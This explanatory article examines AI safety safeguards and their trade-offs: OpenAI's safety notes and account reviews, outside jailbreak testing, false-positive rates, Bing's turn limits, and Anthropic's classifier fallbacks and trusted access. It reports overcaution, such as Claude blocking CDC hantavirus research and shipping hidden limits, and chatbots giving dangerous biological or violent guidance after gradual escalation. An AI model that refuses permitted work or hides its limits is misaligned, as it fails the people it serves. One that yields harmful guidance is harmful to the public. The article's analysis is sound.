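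A separate model, trained for reasoning about safety, writes a short factual note about the earlier conversation. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT can then calm the conversation down, withhold details or suggest a safer alternative. OpenAI distinguishes these notes from ordinary memory, which personalises replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note and how long it should remain relevant. For now, the notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but OpenAI may extend the method to biology and cybersecurity.

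In its own tests across several conversations, OpenAI measured how often GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, gave the intended safe response in difficult conversations that OpenAI wrote to imitate high-risk situations. Safe responses improved by 52 per cent in cases of harm to others and by 39 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm. These percentages describe changes in the model's test responses, not the share of its responses that are safe or a fall in the number of people harmed.

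OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after the change, but simple arithmetic puts a limit on the starting point. If the share of safe responses was *s* before and rose by a proportion *g*, the new share is *s*(1 + *g*). This can't exceed 100 per cent, so

*s* ≤ 1 / (1 + *g*)

The original share was at most 66 per cent for *g* = 0.52 and at most 72 per cent for *g* = 0.39. The model must therefore have failed at least a third of the harm-to-others cases before the update. The published improvement is consistent with the model now failing about 9 per cent of those cases, if the original share was 60 per cent, or about 39 per cent, if it was 40 per cent.

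The update also changed how OpenAI trained the model to use context, so the summaries may not account for all of the improvement. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 per cent in harm-to-others cases. The model already had the earlier text of those conversations in its input, so the training presumably accounts for most of that gain. Testing the same model with and without the summaries would show how much they add.

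OpenAI also rated the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because a mistake in a note can make the assistant wary of someone who said nothing alarming, and the announcement doesn't mention any way for users to read or correct the notes. A few notes could also contain serious errors without lowering the average much. Because only existing notes can be rated, the scores don't measure how often the system failed to write one when it should have.

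OpenAI reports that responses in everyday chats were broadly comparable with and without the notes, and that users showed no meaningful preference. That is plausible, because the notes should rarely be used in an ordinary chat. The people most likely to notice a difference are those with a note on file who later ask an innocent question, and the announcement gives no separate result for them.

OpenAI extended the approach in October 2026. ChatGPT can now respond more cautiously to questions that look harmless if recent chats contain signs of possible violence, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*.

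### Reviewing accounts

Account review covers the most text and involves both people and software. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems flag a conversation or an account, and trained staff then read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. Staff can dismiss the case, pass it on for a fuller investigation or ban the user. After a ban, OpenAI tries to close the person's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. If the company finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, it notifies the police.

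Account review can connect the parts of a task that someone has split across many conversations, but it usually happens after the model has answered, as it did in the spying campaign that Anthropic uncovered in September 2025.

Protection depends heavily on how staff respond to a flag, as a case in Canada shows. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a user for possible violence. Staff reviewed and banned the account but did not tell the police. About eight months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), the same person allegedly killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

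O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI's rules then required. After the police released the suspect's name, OpenAI discovered a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed. The company has since loosened its criteria and can now refer a case even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the banned account under the new rules. DW reports that Sam Altman apologised for not alerting the police.

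OpenAI had been making about 15 to 30 police referrals a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. At a meeting in summer 2025, investigators argued for many more referrals, while the legal team wanted to give users more privacy. The company also said an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family.

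OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). At that pace it would make over 800 in a year, at least 27 times the earlier number. The increase shows that the company changed its practice, but not how many referrals prevented violence or how many sent officers to the home of someone who was writing fiction or venting. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, covering the second half of 2026, in early 2027, and data on these outcomes would be more useful to readers than another total.

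Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and clear someone dangerous. A woman suing OpenAI alleges that its software flagged her former partner's account over "mass casualty weapons", and that the company suspended the account, then restored it after a human review. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* reports that police later arrested him and that he faced charges including communicating bomb threats. No court has ruled on her claims.

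Reporting is much more routine for material that software can match against known files. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children for January to June 2026. To assess a threat in a chat, someone usually has to read private messages and judge what the user meant. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Authorities can also obtain stored conversations by requesting them. Governments made 146 requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026.

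Some newer measures are designed to intervene before a ban is needed. OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that the company might pause an account after several such chats. This could interrupt a conversation while it is still developing, but it also makes false alarms more serious, since they could end a harmless chat or count toward a pause.

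### Testing by outsiders

Almost all the figures above come from companies testing their own safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose staff include former OpenAI and Google employees, provides a partial check. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to answer questions about a biological weapon. When it refused, they turned to their own software.

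The AI Security Institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. But in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it found that one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. The time needed rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

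A single figure for how long it takes to jailbreak a model hides large differences between subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) said that his team needed about five hours to get past one model's protections against biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributes the difference to companies' deliberate investment in a few subjects. A developer's results on biological weapons are therefore little reassurance to a bank or a parent worried about other harms.

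More capable models aren't automatically more resistant to jailbreaks. In data Davies presented, general capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). Developers have to build the protection separately, and he found large differences between companies.

Outside testers find more when they can look inside the system. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with the protections removed, and internal policy documents, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. Anthropic gave British and American government testers access to its classifiers. The testers found a universal jailbreak so serious that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of repairing the existing ones. An ordinary attacker has none of this access and may need more time than the testers did. But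 attackers can share what they learn and keep trying for months after a test has ended.

New attack techniques can also quickly make a test result outdated. In February 2026, a month after Anthropic's paper on its new classifiers, the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers need to repeat their tests when attacks improve, even if the model hasn't changed.

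The institute concentrates on expert attackers, and other organisations test what ordinary customers get. Bonifacic (2026) writes in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens and found failures in five key areas. A test that scores only the chatbot's replies would have missed one finding, which concerned alerts to parents. Parents can't read their children's chats and depend on OpenAI to warn them, but the alerts often came late or never arrived when teen accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*.

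## What do the safeguards cost ordinary users, and how do developers decide?

Even an accurate filter will stop far more harmless conversations than harmful ones if the harmful ones are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 95 per cent of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. In ten million conversations, 100 would be harmful. The filter would flag 95 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

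The filter in this example is still good, since it misses only five out of 100 harmful conversations. Whether catching 95 people justifies 10,000 interruptions depends on what those people wanted to do and what an interruption involves. An interrupted user might lose their account, get a refusal or just get an answer from a slightly weaker model.

Safeguards are more likely to interrupt harmless users in long conversations, because the chance of a mistaken stop adds up over many messages, as the chance of a harmful reply does. If a filter wrongly stops 0.1 per cent of harmless messages and its mistakes are independent, a harmless user who sends 100 messages has about a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one interruption. To bring that down to 1 per cent, the filter would have to make a tenth as many mistakes. Someone who works with the assistant all week might therefore notice a filter that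 someone asking for a recipe probably never would.

In practice, false alarms cluster around certain subjects, so they aren't independent. Suppose one user in 100 gets all of them and sends as many messages as the average user. The filter would then stop 10 per cent of that person's messages, with a 65 per cent chance of stopping at least one of the first ten. The average across all users would still be 0.1 per cent. A developer could therefore report a low overall rate of false alarms for a product that a virologist finds unusable.

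### Microsoft's five-turn limit

In February 2023, Microsoft responded to problems in long conversations with its Bing search chatbot by cutting those conversations short. It had just opened the chatbot to a limited group of testers. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a series of posts for those testers, the chatbot could become repetitive in sessions of 15 or more questions, or users could provoke it into unhelpful replies in the wrong tone. Microsoft suggested that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers* describes the chatbot calling a user an "enemy" and asking them to stop talking to it.

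From 17 February, Microsoft ended each session after five turns and limited each user to 50 turns a day. Starting a new session cleared the earlier text from the model's input. Microsoft said the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Those figures don't show how many people had conversations longer than five turns but well short of 50 messages, the group the limit affected most.

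Within days, testers asked for longer chats. Microsoft acknowledged the requests in its next post and said that a handful of cases had prompted the limit, and that its internal testing would not typically have found sessions that long. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reports the first small increase. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* cover later increases.

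| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| The following week | 6 | 60 |
| Before 25 March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

A turn limit doesn't depend on what users write, so it can't single out a student whose questions resemble a poisoner's. It works best against problems caused by accumulated text. In Allan Brooks's case, a limit would have repeatedly removed the earlier mutual encouragement from the model's input, unless memory or Brooks himself had brought it back. It does little against a deliberate attacker, who can copy the useful parts of one session into the next. Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards of three leading assistants within five turns, so even the original limit might not have stopped them. Today, such a limit would also make an assistant almost useless for writing software or editing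 a long document, which may take hundreds of turns.

### Claude and the hantavirus outbreak

Filters sometimes wrongly stop people who are doing urgent work. In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Claude's restrictions had hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during an outbreak of hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents. According to Digital Trends, the restrictions interfered with the researchers' work with information about a pathogen. The Next Web makes the stronger claim that Claude blocked them. Both articles summarise the Journal's investigation, so they don't confirm each other. Neither reports what the researchers asked, how long the problem lasted or whether it delayed the response to the outbreak.

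Claude's safety filters can interrupt harmless questions about the same virus. In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, a forum user called pell describes asking Claude how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. The product paused the chat and displayed a notice that the safety filters of Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes pause "normal, safe chats", with an offer to continue with Sonnet 4, an older model. One person's experience can't establish how often this happened, but the notice shows that the company expected such mistakes.

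OpenAI faced the opposite criticism in the same investigation. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI executives didn't want ChatGPT to refuse too many biology questions, because people in public health and drug discovery depend on the answers. Yet by 2024 the company's internal tests had reportedly shown that extended questioning could get ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance. According to The Decoder, employees kept finding problematic responses after GPT-5's release in 2025, and some users who asked about poisons got detailed answers.

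The executives' concern was reasonable, and the CDC episode is an example of what they wanted to avoid. But developers hear much more about mistaken refusals than about harmful answers, because a scientist who gets a refusal can complain, post a screenshot or cancel a subscription, while someone planning a poisoning has no reason to report a useful answer. A company that adjusts its safeguards mainly in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen them, unless it also searches for harmful answers that got through.

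### Why some subjects get much stricter treatment

A simple calculation shows why a developer might block nearly every question about viruses while answering most questions about locks. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the harm that an answer would add, and *C* the cost of refusing someone legitimate. Refusing does less damage on average if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

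*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If the harm, *H*, is ten times as bad as a mistaken refusal, the developer should refuse when the chance of harm is above about 9 per cent. If it is a million times as bad, a chance of one in a million is enough to justify refusing, and a filter that strict would block many biology students. Nobody can estimate *H* precisely for an epidemic, so people who agree about everything else can reach very different conclusions about how strict the filter should be.

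Anthropic reasoned similarly about Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic, even though it expected this to frustrate legitimate users.

*H* covers only the harm that the answer adds, so it depends on what the model can do that a search engine or an older model can't. Developers therefore test each new model's abilities and add stronger safeguards in a subject once the model reaches a set threshold. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, and Fortune (2025) reported in June that the company expected upcoming models to reach the framework's high-risk level in biology, at which they might help people with little scientific training.

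OpenAI rated GPT-5 "High" for biological and chemical risk at its launch and added safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It makes sense to act on a lower standard of proof, because waiting for definitive evidence might have meant waiting for an attack. According to The Decoder, the Journal also found that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating that autumn. OpenAI rates the later GPT-5.6 models High. Without the evidence behind each decision, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI lowered GPT-5's rating because its measurements improved or because it became more willing to accept risk.

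Anthropic introduced the level 3 protections of its AI Safety Levels system in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, according to IntuitionLabs. In *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic explains that the company wanted at the time to "narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses rather than block every one.

A year later, the company was no longer sure that a narrow filter was enough. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives two reasons: well-resourced groups might want help with very risky research, and the models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, they did better than specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

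Under this approach, customers may find that the newest and most expensive model answers fewer of their questions than the one it replaced. This is consistent from the developer's point of view, because a more capable model's answers could do more harm. The approach also limits the strictest measures to very few subjects. Fraud and encouragement of delusions can seriously harm individuals, but they don't bring a model to these thresholds.

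### What can an assistant do instead of refusing?

Developers can also reduce *C*, so that each mistake hurts the user less, for example by having the assistant give a partial answer. If a novelist asks how a burglar would defeat a particular alarm, the assistant can describe the burglar's preparations and a mistake that nearly gives him away, but leave out steps that would work on a real alarm. This gives the novelist nearly everything the scene needs and a real burglar almost nothing he could use, so the assistant doesn't have to guess which of them is asking.

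Partial answers are riskier in a conversation than in a single exchange. Each one gives the user something to ask about next, which is how gradual escalation works, and several answers that are safe separately may be harmful when combined. A flat refusal gives the user less to build on. An assistant that gives a partial answer should also say that it has left something out, because a chemistry student who mistakes an incomplete procedure for a complete one could get hurt.

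Fable 5, by contrast, switches to a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) when its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. The classifiers also look for distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model. Anthropic calls the switch a "fallback" and argues that an answer from Opus is far better for the user than a refusal.

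Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, according to Anthropic's early data. That rate can't be compared directly with the 0.05 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues measured for an earlier system, because a session may contain many exchanges and Fable's classifiers cover far more subjects. It is also an average over all users, so a programmer who never works on security may see no fallbacks, while a biologist would have seen them constantly.

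In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent in its tests, and Fable 5 could now help with most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful requests and professional research that could be misused. If that's right, the company now thinks it is safe to answer about 85 of every 100 biology requests that the original classifier diverted. The announcement gives no figure for harmful requests that the new version misses, so readers can't tell how much safety, if any, the company gave up.

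Anthropic said the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while it improved the classifier. People who wanted Fable 5 for other work therefore got it sooner, at the expense of people with biology questions. Those users still had Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's best generally available model until then, so they lost fairly little. But when each mistake does little damage, it is tempting to accept more of them. In the formula, halving *C* roughly halves the probability of harm at which the developer should step in, as long as *H* is much larger than *C*.

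Even a perfect classifier would leave many scientists dissatisfied. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, now Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Much of this work is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can heal or harm. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic diverts such requests on purpose, so it doesn't count them as false positives, although to the scientist they are still refusals of legitimate work. A published false-positive rate may therefore leave out the users most affected by the safeguards.

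The fallback also works differently for businesses. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's own apps switched models automatically, but a customer using the programming interface got a refusal unless they had turned the fallback on. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer. A business that overlooks the log could blame the wrong model for a weak answer.

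Anthropic launched Fable 5 with hidden limits on its help with developing advanced AI models, and made them visible to users only later. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), while warning that users might get more false positives as the company refined the classifiers. A hidden limit can be worse for an honest user than a refusal, because someone who doesn't know that an answer is deliberately weak has no reason to look for a better one.

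Handing requests to a weaker model is safe only if that model is too weak to help. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, September 2026) describes a user connected to a military research institute who wanted help with a grant application for research to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. When Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which hide a person's location. Anthropic limits some suspicious accounts to older models. Those accounts can't use the newest abilities, but they can still get some help from the older models.

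### Trusted access

Professionals who need a model's full abilities can sometimes get them through trusted access, which gives vetted users what the developer withholds from the public. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally and offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work. Its successor, Mythos 5, is the same underlying model as Fable 5, but Anthropic lifts the cybersecurity safeguards for these partners. For biology, Anthropic planned to give selected researchers the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

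The schemes have since grown. A Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards, although IntuitionLabs describes it as invite-only. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says security teams can now apply for advanced abilities on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as Mythos 5.1.

Vetting helps because it can identify groups of users among whom harmful requests are rarer. In the illustration at the start, the filter wrongly stopped about 105 conversations for each one it correctly caught. If harmful requests were ten times rarer among verified hospital laboratories, the same filter would wrongly stop more than 1,000 for each one it correctly caught, so relaxing it for them makes sense. But this estimate depends on reliable vetting. A scheme that gives verified users stronger abilities attracts impostors, and some hackers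 already appear to use AI accounts stolen from businesses.

Confirming a user's identity also doesn't reveal their intentions. The people in Anthropic's September report included working scientists and state-backed research groups, some of whom could presumably have proved their credentials. Anthropic acknowledged that intent is hard to judge in biology because vaccine research and weapons research can use the same methods. It withheld the scientists' names partly because naming them might harm legitimate research. Developers therefore still need to do some monitoring of users they have admitted to a trusted-access scheme.

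Other people have good reasons to ask but no institution to vouch for them. A student, an independent security researcher or a small laboratory may not qualify for trusted access, or may not have time to apply. Large institutions also need to have access in advance. It could have spared the CDC researchers their trouble with Claude, but only if they already had it when the outbreak began.

Monitoring also affects ordinary users' privacy. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers. It says it needs the data to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to find false positives. It doesn't use the data to train new models, and it logs every case in which an employee looks at it. A safeguard that connects conversations has to store them, and a business handling confidential documents may mind this more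 than an occasional refusal.

### When a safeguard fails, other users may pay

Users can also lose access to a model because a safeguard is too weak. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Two days later, according to Nolan (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about the model with senior US officials. Amazon researchers had reportedly used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that the model was supposed to withhold. The Trump administration then cut off foreign access to the model, reportedly also because it feared unauthorised Chinese access. On 12 June, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

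Before the release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work on everything, in the cybersecurity safeguards. They didn't find one, although the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress. Amazon's researchers found one series of prompts that worked in a sensitive subject, and that was enough to worry the government. Everyone lost access to the model, including people who had never asked about hacking.

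More than 100 technology and security executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to reverse the decision. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, they argued that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders" and that no real risk justified it. The first point is hard to dispute, since defenders use these models to find flaws in computer systems before criminals do. The second depends on the usefulness of the information Amazon's researchers obtained, which the public can't judge. The government later lifted its export controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations.

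The suspension also complicates the tradeoff between safety and usefulness. A stricter filter would have annoyed more users in the first week, but if it had stopped Amazon's researchers, everyone might have kept access to the model. A developer that considers only the direct harm of an answer will set *H* too low, because a failure that alarms officials can also lead to restrictions on everyone.

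### Strict or open by default?

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says people rarely ask a model outright to build a biological weapon, according to Leong. He says the danger comes from specialised help in small steps, each of which lowers a technical barrier. If he is right, a narrow filter for obvious weapons questions will miss most of the dangerous requests, and a broad one will inevitably stop many real scientists. Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* notes that Anthropic accepts blocking some legitimate queries for this reason.

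David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University who has advised the US government on biological threats, tested a chatbot for an AI company before its release. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that he was also alarmed when the chatbot told him how to plan a massacre. Relman can recognise a dangerous answer, but his reaction doesn't show how much the same answer would help someone without his training.

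The virologist Gustavo Palacios doubts that chatbots make such weapons easy to produce. The randomised laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports him, because beginners with mid-2025 assistants did not complete more of the work than those without. If the practical steps remain the main obstacle, refusing biology questions greatly hinders researchers and prevents little harm. But newer models may help more, and a skilled scientist needs less practical instruction than a beginner.

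OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) adds that scientists and public institutions can use advanced models to identify biological threats earlier and develop countermeasures faster, so a refusal can make the public less safe. This is a strong argument for giving powerful models to public-health agencies but a weaker one for giving everyone the same abilities, because most of the protective work happens in institutions that a developer could vet. The two sides therefore disagree less about known laboratories than about anonymous users, and neither side has good data on how many legitimate researchers among them the developer turns away.

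Both companies also have money at stake. In 2026, Anthropic announced plans for its own drug programmes, and it bought the startup Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. These plans give Anthropic a strong financial reason to want its models to be good at biology and available to paying scientists. Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, said of medical progress and risk, "we're always balancing these things". Critics have repeatedly accused OpenAI of putting commercial interests ahead of safety. Its executives' reluctance to refuse health researchers served its business as well as public health.

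Commercial interests can favour either stricter or looser safeguards. The classifier that detects distillation may keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it also protects Anthropic from cheaper competitors. A suspension like the one in June costs sales, and a lawsuit can too, so developers have a financial reason to be cautious. Customers push for looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version in September 2026, listed safeguards, price and data retention among the complaints the company had begun to address.
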